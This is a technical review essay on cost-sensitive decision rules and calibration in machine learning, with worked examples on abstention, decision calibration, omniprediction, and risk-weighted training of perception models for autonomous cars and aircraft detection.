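The empirical threshold is safer when the scores are badly calibrated or aren't probabilities, and the team has plenty of reviewed cases near the threshold, including enough of the costly kind. These cases must come from the conditions in which the system will operate and include shapes that the model passed over, since a team that reviews only the alarms will never count a missed child. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the team must search for a new empirical threshold whenever the costs or class frequencies change, whereas one recalibration works for all thresholds. When costly cases are rare, the theoretical threshold is usually safer, because a recalibration curve draws on all the held-out data. But the curve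 must be accurate at probabilities as low as 0.01, which a good average fit doesn't guarantee.

### Abstaining and asking a human

A decision rule can include the option of not deciding. In a simple version that Zhao and colleagues describe, a correct label costs 0, a wrong label costs 1, and "I don't know" costs β. If the most likely class has probability m, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − m. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − m > β, or

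m < 1 − β.

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every error. If that loss is 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the system should name a class only when it is at least 80 percent likely. It would therefore accept "bag" at a probability of 0.90, despite a 0.03 probability that the object is a child.

With unequal costs, the same reasoning gives a range of probabilities in which to ask for help. Suppose a clinic's software estimates the probability p that a mole is a melanoma. A needless biopsy costs 1, sending a patient with melanoma home costs 99, and a dermatologist's review costs 0.2. If the dermatologist is always right, review is cheaper than sending the patient home when 99p > 0.2, and cheaper than an immediate biopsy when 1 − p > 0.2. The clinic should ask for a review when p is between about 0.002 and 0.8. For a review price of R, the general condition is

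R / FN < p < 1 − R / FP.

No such range exists once R reaches FP × FN / (FP + FN), which here is 0.99.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and these add to the price. Suppose the dermatologist misses 5 percent of melanomas and orders a biopsy for 10 percent of harmless moles. A review then has an expected cost of

0.2 + 0.05 × 99p + 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 4.85p.

The range of melanoma probabilities for which a review is the best choice shrinks to between 0.3 and 12 percent. Above 12 percent, an immediate biopsy is better, because the risk that the dermatologist wrongly clears a melanoma outweighs the benefit of avoiding some biopsies. A review is also harder to justify when reviewers are busy and other patients have to wait. A fast-moving car has no time to consult a person, but slowing down is a similar intermediate action.

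### How much miscalibration a decision can tolerate

No real model's probabilities are perfect. The usual measure of this error is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that ECE can exaggerate how much this error harms decisions. In their example, half the forecasts give a 0.4 chance of rain, and it rains after 20 percent of them. The other half give 0.6, and it rains after 80 percent. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change what they do.

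A forecast of 0.4 when the true chance of rain is 0.2 leaves someone with a threshold of 0.3 worse off, because this person takes an umbrella. If carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 0.3 and getting soaked is a loss of 0.7, the expected loss from taking it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The expected loss from leaving it at home is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that correcting the forecasts could gain anyone, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

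ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

An ECE of 0.01 therefore guarantees that miscalibration adds no more than 0.02 to any user's average loss per decision, if losses are at most 1. The car's losses go up to 99, so its guarantee is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 per shape, which is worse than the loss from braking for everything. A useful guarantee for the car would need a far smaller ECE, or evidence about calibration near its threshold.

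CDL is also hard to measure. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that no finite amount of data is enough to estimate it in general. A model rarely gives exactly the same score twice, so the data can't show whether the true frequency jumps up and down between neighbouring scores. If the measure is restricted to corrections that never decrease as the score rises, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error.

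The same paper shows that, with enough data, isotonic regression using pool adjacent violators does about as well as the best non-decreasing correction for every bounded proper loss, even though each loss could favour a different one. A developer can therefore run it once without knowing how anyone weighs different errors. The proof covers two classes, and Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues leave the case of more than two open.

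### Decision calibration

Full calibration is usually unachievable with many classes. It requires that, among all images given 0.90 for "bag", 0.07 for "shadow" and 0.03 for "child", the three classes appear in exactly those proportions, and likewise for every other combination of probabilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker condition called decision calibration, which considers only differences that could affect somebody's choice. A model is decision calibrated for a group of users if the average loss each user calculates from its probabilities equals their actual average loss, both under their own decision rule and under the rule of anyone else in the group. Users then can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another user's losses, and they know their average loss in advance. Knowing it in advance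 is valuable to a hospital that never learns what happened to some of its patients.

This definition also shows when weaker kinds of calibration are enough. Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence calibration, which checks only the most likely class, is the same as decision calibration for users who face the losses in Chow's rule. Confidence calibration is therefore enough for someone who regards all errors as equal and wants to know when to abstain, but it is not enough for the car.

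Full calibration amounts to decision calibration for all possible users, including those with an enormous number of actions. Zhao and colleagues instead limit users to K actions. They prove that the number of examples required then grows only polynomially with K, the number of classes and 1/ε. Their algorithm starts from a finished model and repeats two steps:

1. Find the decision rule that divides the predictions into K groups, one for each action, with the largest total gap between predicted and actual class frequencies.
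2. Shift the predictions in each group by that group's average gap.

If the model gives the shapes the car drives past an average child probability of 0.002, but a fraction 0.004 of them are children, the algorithm adds 0.002 to the child probability of every shape in that group. It stops after at most a constant multiple of K/ε² rounds, and the model's squared error doesn't get materially worse.

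Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network that sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90 percent accuracy. Under a loss function based on medical knowledge, the hospital's actual losses were generally much higher than the network's probabilities implied, and recalibration nearly closed the gap. With 500 random loss functions and three actions, about five rounds shrank the gap, but the decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the benefit was smaller and overfitting was worse. The random losses came from a normal distribution, so they rarely had a ratio like 99 to 1. The permitted error ε also scales with the size of the losses, which weakens the guarantee for the car in the same way as the bound on CDL.

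The theory assumes that users care about average loss. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, extend it to users such as investors who give extra weight to extreme losses. Describing such preferences can take a very large number of variables, m, and Tang and colleagues prove that even checking decision calibration then requires at least on the order of √m examples. They remove this dependence by assuming that users choose somewhat randomly, taking each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected loss), so that a larger β makes them favour the better action more strongly. With β = 1, the car would drive past the shape on the road 12 percent of the time, even though the expected loss of braking is lower by 2.

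### Omniprediction

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that recalibration doesn't answer the argument for tailored losses. On a square like the one Buja and colleagues used, the angle of the best straight boundary changes with the cost ratio. Recalibrating a linear model with Platt scaling or isotonic regression can shift its boundary but can't change the angle.

Omniprediction instead allows the predictor to be more complex than the rules it competes with. An omnipredictor is a single model f that competes with the best rule in a class C for every loss in a family L. For each loss ℓ, a user applies the ordinary decision rule k_ℓ to the model's probabilities, and the result must satisfy

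E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(f(x)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε, with the minimum over all rules c in C.

The rule c can differ for each loss, while f stays the same. On the square, an omnipredictor built from just the two coordinates comes close to the lowest possible cost at every cost ratio.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues build omnipredictors through multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. The algorithm takes points with similar predictions and checks whether any rule in C still helps to predict their outcomes. If one does, the algorithm uses it to refine the predictions. The final model is no longer linear, so the method doesn't help a developer whose hardware can run only a small model. The guarantee is also relative to C, so if every rule in C is bad at recognising children, the omnipredictor may be too.

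The early methods needed a lot of data. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, note that one from 2023 needed a number of examples proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε² for minimising a single loss. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is ten billion examples rather than a hundred. Their own algorithm can serve every user with almost no more data than a single loss requires. However, it produces a randomised predictor, which picks at random from many models each time. The same picture could therefore get different probabilities on two occasions, which makes the system harder to inspect.

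*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) removes the randomness for two-class problems while keeping nearly the same efficiency. It also proves that multicalibration is a strictly harder goal than omniprediction. With n examples, multicalibration error can't in general shrink faster than n^(−2/5), while an omnipredictor's error can shrink at about n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, these rates give errors of about 0.004 and 0.001 for a million examples. In the paper's tests on simulated data and sales forecasts, the methods based on multicalibration performed worse, as expected from the theory.

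Gibbs and Tibshirani also show why the comparison has to be with a limited class C. Matching the best possible decisions for every user is as hard as learning the true probabilities. Assuming only that the probability changes smoothly with the k features, the error from n examples can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/(k+2)). With ten features and a million examples, that is about 0.3.

An earlier general method needed more examples as the number of classes grew. According to *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), it needed roughly (1/ε)^(4k+2) examples for k classes, or (1/ε)^14 for bags, shadows and children. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that much simpler predictors can be enough when the competitors are linear models and the losses belong to a family that includes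 squared error and log loss. With two classes, the predictor needs only one weighted sum of the features and an increasing curve that converts it into a probability. With three classes, two weighted sums are enough. This doesn't contradict the example of the square, because these losses apply to a model's numerical score, whereas the tilting boundary minimises the weighted error of yes-or-no decisions. For two or three classes and sufficiently smooth losses, about 1/ε² examples are enough to learn such a predictor, but the paper doesn't provide an algorithm that finds it quickly in general.

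## The case for training perception on what its errors lead to

The loss of 99 for a missed child is an average over very different situations. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a child standing in the road, and its camera misses the child for half a second. If the child is 40 metres away, the car can still brake gently, but at 15 metres it has to make an emergency stop. At 3 metres, the car reaches the child before its brakes respond, so the miss makes no difference.

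Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car must brake from its closing speed v, the distance R to the object and the delay t before the brakes respond. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2(R − v·t)).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, missing the child for half a second raises the required braking from 1.4 to 1.6 metres per second squared if the child is 40 metres away, and from 4.2 to 7.1 if the child is 15 metres away. The limit on a dry road is about 10.

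A fixed weight for each class treats all these misses alike. Weights for individual examples, like the ones Scott used for charity letters, can account for distance and speed. But the harm also depends on what the controller does next. Missing the child has no consequences if the car is already stopping for a red light, and a false alarm that makes one controller brake might make another change lanes.

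*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual definition of risk, exposure times severity. Ordinary training accounts for exposure because common situations appear often in the data, but developers have to add severity through loss weights or sampling. Classifying a person as road is more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck, yet standard log loss doesn't reflect that difference. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that a planner can't reliably avoid an obstacle that the perception system has missed or placed too far away, unless the planner becomes too cautious about everything.

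Researchers who accept these arguments try to measure each error's severity directly. They work out how the controller would respond to it, and train the perception model to avoid the errors that lead to harm.

### Scoring a prediction by the decision it causes

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, give this idea a general form. Let c be the true costs of the available options and ĉ the predicted costs. Write w(ĉ) for the decision that would be best if the predictions were true, and z(c) for the lowest cost that anyone could have achieved. The loss is

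c · w(ĉ) − z(c),

which is the extra cost of acting on the prediction instead of the truth.

Suppose a driver can choose between two routes that will take 20 and 25 minutes. A forecast of 26 and 24 minutes is fairly accurate, with a squared error of 37, but it leads the driver to take the slower route and waste 5 minutes, so its decision loss is 5. A forecast of 40 and 60 minutes has a squared error of 1,625, but the driver takes the faster route, so its decision loss is 0.

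This matters in training when the model can't fit the data. Suppose a back road always takes 24 minutes, while the motorway takes 10 minutes until traffic reaches level 3, when it takes 50. The model can only draw a straight line through the motorway times:

| Traffic level x | Motorway, actual | Line A: 2 + 12x | Line B: 5 + 8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 26 | 21 |
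| 3 | 50 | 38 | 29 |

Line A has a squared error of 480, the lowest of any straight line. But at level 2 it predicts 26 minutes for the motorway, so the driver takes the back road and loses 14 minutes. Line B has a higher squared error, 596, but leads to the right choice every time.

The driver could also keep line A and subtract 5 minutes from its forecasts before comparing them with the back road. Like moving a decision threshold, this would fix every decision without retraining. With more than one feature, a constant correction may not be enough, because the boundary between the two choices can have the wrong slope, as it did on the square that Buja and colleagues used.

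Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the same effect with 20 data points and two straight lines, one for each route. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross far from the point where the driver should switch routes. Minimizing the decision loss instead gives lines that fit the data very poorly but lead to no wrong decisions. In larger tests on shortest-path problems, the advantage of training for decisions grew as the model became more misspecified.

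Like the cost of braking or driving on, the decision loss gives training no slope to follow, so Elmachtoub and Grigas derive a convex surrogate called SPO+. For two routes it takes a simple form. If one route is really faster by d minutes, and the model predicts that it is faster by g minutes, the surrogate is

max(0, d − 2g).

For the forecast of 26 and 24 minutes, d = 5 and g = −2, so the surrogate loss is 9, above the true decision loss of 5. The surrogate is zero when the predicted gap g is at least half the real gap d.

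They prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss, given full knowledge of the data's distribution, if the uncertain costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. The car's losses do neither. For the shape on the road, braking is better by 99 with probability 0.03, and driving on is better by 1 with probability 0.97. If g is the predicted advantage of braking, the expected surrogate loss is

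0.03 × max(0, 99 − 2g) + 0.97 × max(0, 1 + 2g).

This is lowest at g = −0.5, so the ideal model under SPO+ would recommend driving on, even though braking has the lower expected loss. Training with the weighted hinge loss would lead to braking in this case. A smooth substitute for the decision loss therefore needs checking when the danger is rare and severe.

### Tracing an error through the controller

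A car makes many decisions in a row, and an error now can matter several seconds later. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, deal with this by simulating the whole loop of perception, control and movement. They take the controller as given and calculate the risk of each possible perception error as follows:

1. Replace the camera and its network with a simple random model of the errors they might make in each state.
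2. Add an error to the true state, let the controller act on the result, and work out the next state.
3. Assign a cost to the outcome, such as how far a pendulum leans at the end of a run.
4. Work backwards from the end to find the distribution of the total future cost after each combination of state s and error ε.
5. Reduce that distribution to a single number, the risk ρ(s, ε).

The last step uses conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. The parameter α sets what share of outcomes is included. At α = 0 the risk is the ordinary expected cost, at α = 0.9 it is the average of the worst tenth, and as α approaches 1 only the worst outcome matters. Corso and colleagues suggest a cautious setting when developers don't yet know what errors the finished network will make.

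If the network estimates the state as ŝ, its training loss is

L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s).

The first term is an ordinary loss such as squared error, and λ sets the weight of the risk. Suppose two errors, +0.2 and −0.2, have risks of 0.1 and 0.5. Both have a squared error of 0.04, but with λ = 0.1 their total losses are 0.05 and 0.09. If the network can't avoid both errors, training will favour the safer one. If every error in a state has the same risk, the second term has no slope, so the network trains as usual.

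Corso and colleagues first tried this on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. A small network estimates the angle and speed from two noisy camera images, and the pendulum fails if it leans more than 45 degrees. When it leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the motor push it back, but an estimate of 0, which is off by the same amount, leaves the motor idle and the pendulum keeps falling.

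With 10,000 training images and ordinary squared error, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 234 steps out of a possible 500. With the risk term, it stayed up for 492 at the best of five settings of α. The most pessimistic setting did worst, at 391 steps, probably because almost every state then counts as high-risk whatever the network's output, so accuracy does little to reduce the risk term.

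Corso and colleagues also used the risk to choose training data. They weighted each state by the risk with the worst error minus the risk with no error, and sampled more images from states with high weights. A pendulum that will fall whatever the error gets a low weight. With 50 training examples, the average rose from 152 steps to the full 500 at the best setting and to 273 at the worst.

### The aircraft test

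The larger experiment used a camera to detect other aircraft. When it detects one, the system gets that aircraft's altitude and course, and a controller decides whether to climb, descend or do nothing. Corso and colleagues trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They counted only missed aircraft as risky, because a false alarm wastes time but doesn't cause a collision.

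For an image that contains an aircraft, the risk term depends on the detector's confidence p:

p × (risk if detected) + (1 − p) × (risk if missed).

Its slope is the difference between the two risks, so training pushes the confidence up most where detection would reduce risk the most. The difference is greatest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision, and small when the aircraft will collide whatever the controller does.

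They then simulated 1,000 encounters in which the aircraft would come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other if neither took action. Most of the improvement came from choosing the training images by risk, which reduced near-collisions by 33 percent. The risk term alone reduced them only slightly, and combining the two methods reduced them by 37 percent.

A detector can also prevent more collisions by reporting an aircraft at lower confidence. Suppose a standard detector allows 40 collisions and causes 10 needless climbs, while a risk-trained one allows 25 collisions and causes 14 needless climbs. If lowering the standard detector's threshold gives the same results, the decision layer can achieve the improvement without risk training. To show that risk training was necessary, researchers have to compare the two detectors over a range of thresholds.

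Corso and colleagues recognise this problem, but instead of running the comparison, they measured precision, the share of reported aircraft that were real, on 1,000 separate images. It was 0.78 for the standard detector and 0.79 for the one trained with both methods, so the second detector wasn't simply reporting more aircraft everywhere. But every test image contained an aircraft, so the figures don't cover false alarms in an empty sky. The standard detector found only 38 percent of the aircraft, so a lower threshold could help. The experiment also didn't include a more cautious controller.

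Adding the risk term has partly the same effect as lowering the detection threshold. Suppose an image has a 0.3 chance of containing an aircraft, and λ times the difference in risk is 2. A detector trained with log loss alone would ideally report 0.30, but with the risk term it would report about 0.45. The remaining argument for training is that this increase varies with the danger. It is hard to vary a threshold in the decision layer the same way, because the system has the other aircraft's altitude and timing only after detecting it. The size of a possible aircraft in the image gives some indication of its distance, so a threshold that varies with size would be a good baseline to compare with the risk term.

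### Training detectors on dangerous errors

Several groups have tried simpler versions of this idea on cars. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* leaves out the controller and weights each pedestrian by distance and by the earliest possible time of a collision. That time is the first moment at which the set of positions the car could reach overlaps the set the pedestrian could reach. The weight, κ, runs from 0 for a pedestrian in no danger to 1 for one in immediate danger.

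The weight enters through focal loss, a variant of log loss that shrinks the penalty on examples the model already classifies well. If the model gives a pedestrian a probability of p, the adapted loss is proportional to

−(1 − p)^(2 − κ) ln p.

For a pedestrian in immediate danger, this weighting multiplies the ordinary focal loss by 1 / (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the pedestrian. The loss is 2.5 times as large when p is 0.6, but only 1.1 times as large when p is 0.1, so the weighting adds little for pedestrians that the model misses almost completely.

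The test used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. Only 159 pedestrians in the test data were in the most dangerous group, within 20 metres and 1.7 seconds of a possible collision. The new loss raised the share of these pedestrians detected from 88.1 to 90.6 percent for one detector, RetinaNet (about four more pedestrians), and from 91.8 to 95.0 percent for another, FCOS (about five more). Precision hardly changed.

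*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* compares the new loss only with other settings of focal loss, and includes no retuned threshold or planner. In one of its comparisons, a RetinaNet trained with a milder focal loss and no safety weights found 89.9 percent of the endangered pedestrians, about one fewer than the safety-trained version. Its precision was higher, at 0.830 against 0.778, so it might have found as many at a lower threshold.

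Liao and colleagues deal with errors of position. Detectors draw a box around each object, and the usual score divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. This treats a box that is a metre too far away like one that is a metre too close, although the first is more likely to cause a collision. Liao and colleagues give more weight to the parts of the true box nearest the car:

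weight = (distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α.

For a vehicle whose ends are 8 and 12 metres away, α = 4 makes the near end count about five times as much as the far end. Extra training with this score moved the predicted boxes closer to the car. It improved two camera-based detectors by about one point or less on a 100-point safety measure, compared with the same amount of extra training on the original loss.

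They then added the score to SparseDrive, a system that learns detection and route planning together. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate fell by almost 30 percent, from 0.111 to 0.078 percent. The general detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, and the planned path stayed about as close to a human driver's as before. These tests used the nuScenes recordings, in which other road users can't respond to the car.

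Liao and colleagues compare their training only with the standard loss, not with a retuned threshold or a more cautious planner. Since the new loss pulls boxes towards the car, an obvious alternative for a conventional planner is to add a safety margin to the near side of every box. If a fixed margin worked as well, developers could adjust it for speed or weather without retraining the detector.

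### Learning from broken rules

Many car controllers contain if-then rules, which provide no gradient for training the perception model. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for the results of its outputs. The detector's boxes go to the controller, the CARLA driving simulator computes the outcome, and four rules score it on collisions, safe distances, unnecessary braking and failure to make progress. The collision score is the square of the car's speed, so faster impacts count for more.

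When a wrong box leads to a violation, the method replaces it with the correct box and trains the detector on the correction, with a weight that depends on the size of the violation. In practice, this is a form of loss weighting in which the simulator supplies the weights. Fan and colleagues trained the detector in clear weather and tested it on a different map, in both clear weather and fog. The total violation scores were:

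| Training signal | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy only | 105.61 | 479.31 |
| Rule violations only | 76.46 | 129.37 |
| Both | 102.28 | 164.04 |

Unnecessary braking did not increase, so the safer results didn't come from stopping for everything. The rules cover objects ahead in the car's own lane. In clear weather, the rule-trained detector's accuracy on these objects was 0.84, compared with 0.54 for the detector trained on accuracy. On all other objects, the rule-trained detector was less accurate, at 0.58 compared with 0.66. Supporters of such training would expect this trade-off.

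The large gain in fog is harder to explain by a better choice of priorities, because the rule-trained detector also became more robust in general. In fog it was more accurate even on objects that the rules ignore (0.40 against 0.05). In clear weather, the combined training signal did slightly worse on collisions than accuracy alone (scores of 45.7 and 42.8). Fan and colleagues used one fixed controller and did not test the accuracy-trained detector with a retuned threshold or a risk-aware planner.

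### Measuring which errors matter

The same calculations can grade a detector without changing its training. Kaul and colleagues score each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required. They score each phantom, an object the detector reports that isn't there, by the average braking it would cause multiplied by how long it lasts. In one recorded scene, a phantom that would have caused braking of 1.46 metres per second squared for 12 seconds scored 17.5 metres per second. Another scored only 9.5 because it lasted 1.5 seconds, although the braking was harder, at 6.4. A third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

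They applied these measures to three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds for concern, which supports the claim that ordinary accuracy scores mostly count harmless errors. In an earlier simulation that Liao and colleagues describe, the correlation with collision rate had an absolute value of 0.70 for a standard accuracy score and 0.93 for a score that also penalised boxes in dangerous positions.

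Criticality measures can also be wrong. The filter that Kaul and colleagues use to find possible collisions has no information about lanes, so about 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the path of the car with the sensors. One phantom detection scored 200 metres per second, a larger loss of speed than is possible for any road car. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find cases to examine, not to certify that a system is safe. A developer who used them as training weights without a better filter would put much of the emphasis on vehicles outside the car's path.

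The study involves no safety-weighted training and no planner, and it uses the same confidence threshold of 0.1 for every detector. On nuScenes, the BEVFusion detector had the lowest total for phantom cars, 4,723 against 39,955 and 60,242 for the other two, but the highest total for missed cars. Lowering its threshold would probably have reduced its total for missed cars and raised its total for phantom cars. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the three detectors' confidence scores are calibrated differently, so the same threshold gives them different operating points.

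### Correcting a finished model

Developers can also account for the controller after training. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) adds a step between a trained perception system and the controller. When the perception system outputs a distance of 20 metres to the vehicle ahead, a second network estimates the range of true distances that could have produced that output. If the range is 14 to 23 metres, the controller receives the most dangerous value, 14. Neither the perception system nor the controller needs retraining.

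This is the kind of risk-aware decision layer that the training studies lack. Miao and colleagues tested it in CARLA on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Their 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with real perception it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the corrected runs took on average 2.8 percent longer than runs with perfect perception.

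Miao and colleagues' safety proof requires the true state to lie within the estimated range. This held for 91.2 percent of the test data, and 12 scenarios stayed unsafe because it didn't always hold. The second network also needed about 5,000 examples with known true states. The study found that changes after training can prevent many failures in simulation, but it compared the method only with uncorrected and perfect perception. Without comparisons to a retuned threshold or a risk-trained detector, we can't tell from it which approach is best.

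*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) also uses the planner to guide perception, by testing how the planner would respond to hypothetical objects. It keeps both the planner and the detector's confidence threshold fixed, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison either.

### When the controller changes

A perception model trained around one controller may not suit another. Overestimating the pendulum's lean is safe with the motor control that Corso and colleagues used, but with a stronger motor it could push the pendulum over the other way. The rule-trained detector in Fan and colleagues' clear-weather test got worse at detecting objects outside the car's lane. That hardly matters if the controller can only speed up and slow down, but it could be dangerous if an update lets the car change lanes.

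One reply is that developers can recalculate the risks and retrain the detector whenever the controller changes. For the aircraft system, Corso and colleagues calculated the risks in less than ten seconds and trained the detector in about 11 hours. Larger systems take longer, and developers would also have to repeat their safety tests after each change.

Another reply is to keep accuracy in the loss, so that the model stays useful for other purposes. Both Corso and colleagues and Fan and colleagues allow for this. In Fan and colleagues' clear-weather test, the combined signal preserved accuracy outside the car's lane, at 0.68, but lost most of the reduction in rule violations. Weights based only on distance and possible collisions, like those for endangered pedestrians, don't depend on any particular controller. But they also don't account for what the controller will do, which was the reason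 for including it in training.

None of these training studies tested a detector with a controller other than the one it was trained with. The nearest evidence comes from Miao and colleagues, who used the same correction with three controllers. It made 6 of 15 unsafe scenarios safe with the first controller, 12 with the second and all 15 with the third. How well a correction works can therefore depend heavily on the controller, even when the correction is not part of training.

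## Does weighting the loss make a model learn what matters?

The driving studies didn't compare weighting dangerous errors more heavily in training with retuning the decision threshold. Researchers have made that comparison on simpler tasks, such as approving loans and reading X-rays. The result depends on what the model can represent, how much data it has and how long it trains.

### Models that can't fit the data

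In *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra use a property of log loss to prove their guarantee for thresholding. Minimising log loss means choosing the parameters that make the training data most likely. If some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, the fitted model converges on that setting as the amount of training data grows.

For a misspecified model, they use two overlapping clouds of points, one stretched horizontally and the other vertically, an example much like the square that Buja and colleagues used. The best straight line between the clouds rotates by 90 degrees as the cost ratio goes from one extreme to the other, and changing the threshold cannot reproduce that rotation.

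The same problem arises when a model has room for only one of two useful features. Suppose a cheap chip can check either whether a shape has a visible face or whether it is moving, but not both. Among 10,000 shapes, 200 are children:

| Feature | Shapes | Children | Probability of a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face visible | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| No face visible | 9,900 | 120 | 0.012 |
| Moving | 5,000 | 190 | 0.038 |
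| Still | 5,000 | 10 | 0.002 |

Checking for a face gives a lower total log loss than checking for movement (699 against 880), because a visible face makes a child very likely. But the probability of a child is above the car's braking threshold of 0.01 with or without a face, so the car brakes for everything, and its total weighted error is 9,800. If the chip checks for movement instead, the car can drive past the still shapes. It then brakes needlessly 4,810 times and fails to brake for 10 children. Each of those children counts as 99 needless stops, so the total is 4,810 + 990 = 5,800.

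With weights of 99 to 1, the total loss is 15,051 for a model that checks for faces and 14,621 for one that checks for movement, so weighted training leads to the movement model. Changing the decision threshold can't fix the face model. Braking only for visible faces gives a weighted error total of 20 + 120 × 99 = 11,900, and never braking gives 19,800.

A larger chip that checks both features would do better still. If the features are independent among children and among harmless shapes, ordinary training with a threshold of 0.01 would lower the cost to about 5,400. Weighting makes better use of a model that is too small, but a larger model may not need it.

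Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra looked for this advantage in real data, using linear models. On datasets of 306 and 748 records, cost-sensitive training did little better than thresholding. On two datasets of 19,020 and 32,561 records, training on a smooth approximation of the actual cost clearly improved the results. They prefer weighted log loss in practice because it gave similar results and is easier to minimise.

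They also tested both methods on data from 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank, where the profit or loss varied by applicant. The average profit per applicant was 3.0 Deutsche Marks with thresholding and 19.8 with weighted training. The standard errors were large, at 18.1 and 14.7, but the improvement was significant in a sign test, which compares the methods applicant by applicant.

Weighting can make overfitting more likely when the heavily weighted class is rare. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra warn that the effective number of examples can be much smaller than the actual number, which increases the risk. A standard formula for weighted samples gives the effective number as (Σw)² / Σw². For 1,000 children with a weight of 99 and 99,000 harmless shapes with a weight of 1, the effective number is 3,960, compared with an actual number of 100,000.

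Even in a linear model, weighting the loss doesn't always turn the decision boundary. In simulations with logistic regression, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) finds that reweighting mostly shifts the boundary sideways and hardly turns it, so changing the threshold would have nearly the same effect. The best line had to turn in Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra's example because their clouds of points differed in shape.

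### Bias against noise

Research on training for decisions, the approach of Elmachtoub and Grigas, has reached a similar conclusion. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three methods:

- Estimate-then-optimise fits a probability model to the data without using the costs, then finds the best decision according to that model.
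- Integrated training chooses the model's parameters by the cost of the decisions they lead to.
- Sample average approximation uses no probability model and picks the decision that would have cost least on past data.

When the model can represent the truth and data are plentiful, estimate-then-optimise does best and sample average approximation does worst. When the model is misspecified, the order reverses. With a well-specified model, estimate-then-optimise is also the least likely to exceed any given level of excess cost.

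Suppose a hospital stocks an antivenom that spoils after a week. Each spare dose costs 1 and each missing dose costs 99, so the hospital should stock enough to meet demand in 99 percent of weeks. If weekly demand follows a normal distribution, the hospital can estimate the mean and spread from every week on record, then calculate the 99th percentile. Or it can pick the stock level that would have cost least in the past, which depends mainly on the few busiest weeks. With a long record, the second estimate has about 3.8 times the variance of the first.

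But if demand has rare surges that a normal distribution can't represent, the calculated level may stay wrong however long the record is, while the direct estimate converges on the right level. Integrated training gives the same answer as the direct estimate here, because adjusting the normal distribution can produce any stock level.

The 2023 theorem reverses the ranking of the methods as soon as the model is even slightly wrong, as every real model is. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the methods with a finite amount of data in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They find that estimate-then-optimise can still be better at avoiding very large losses when the model is nearly right, while integrated training has the advantage when the model is clearly wrong.

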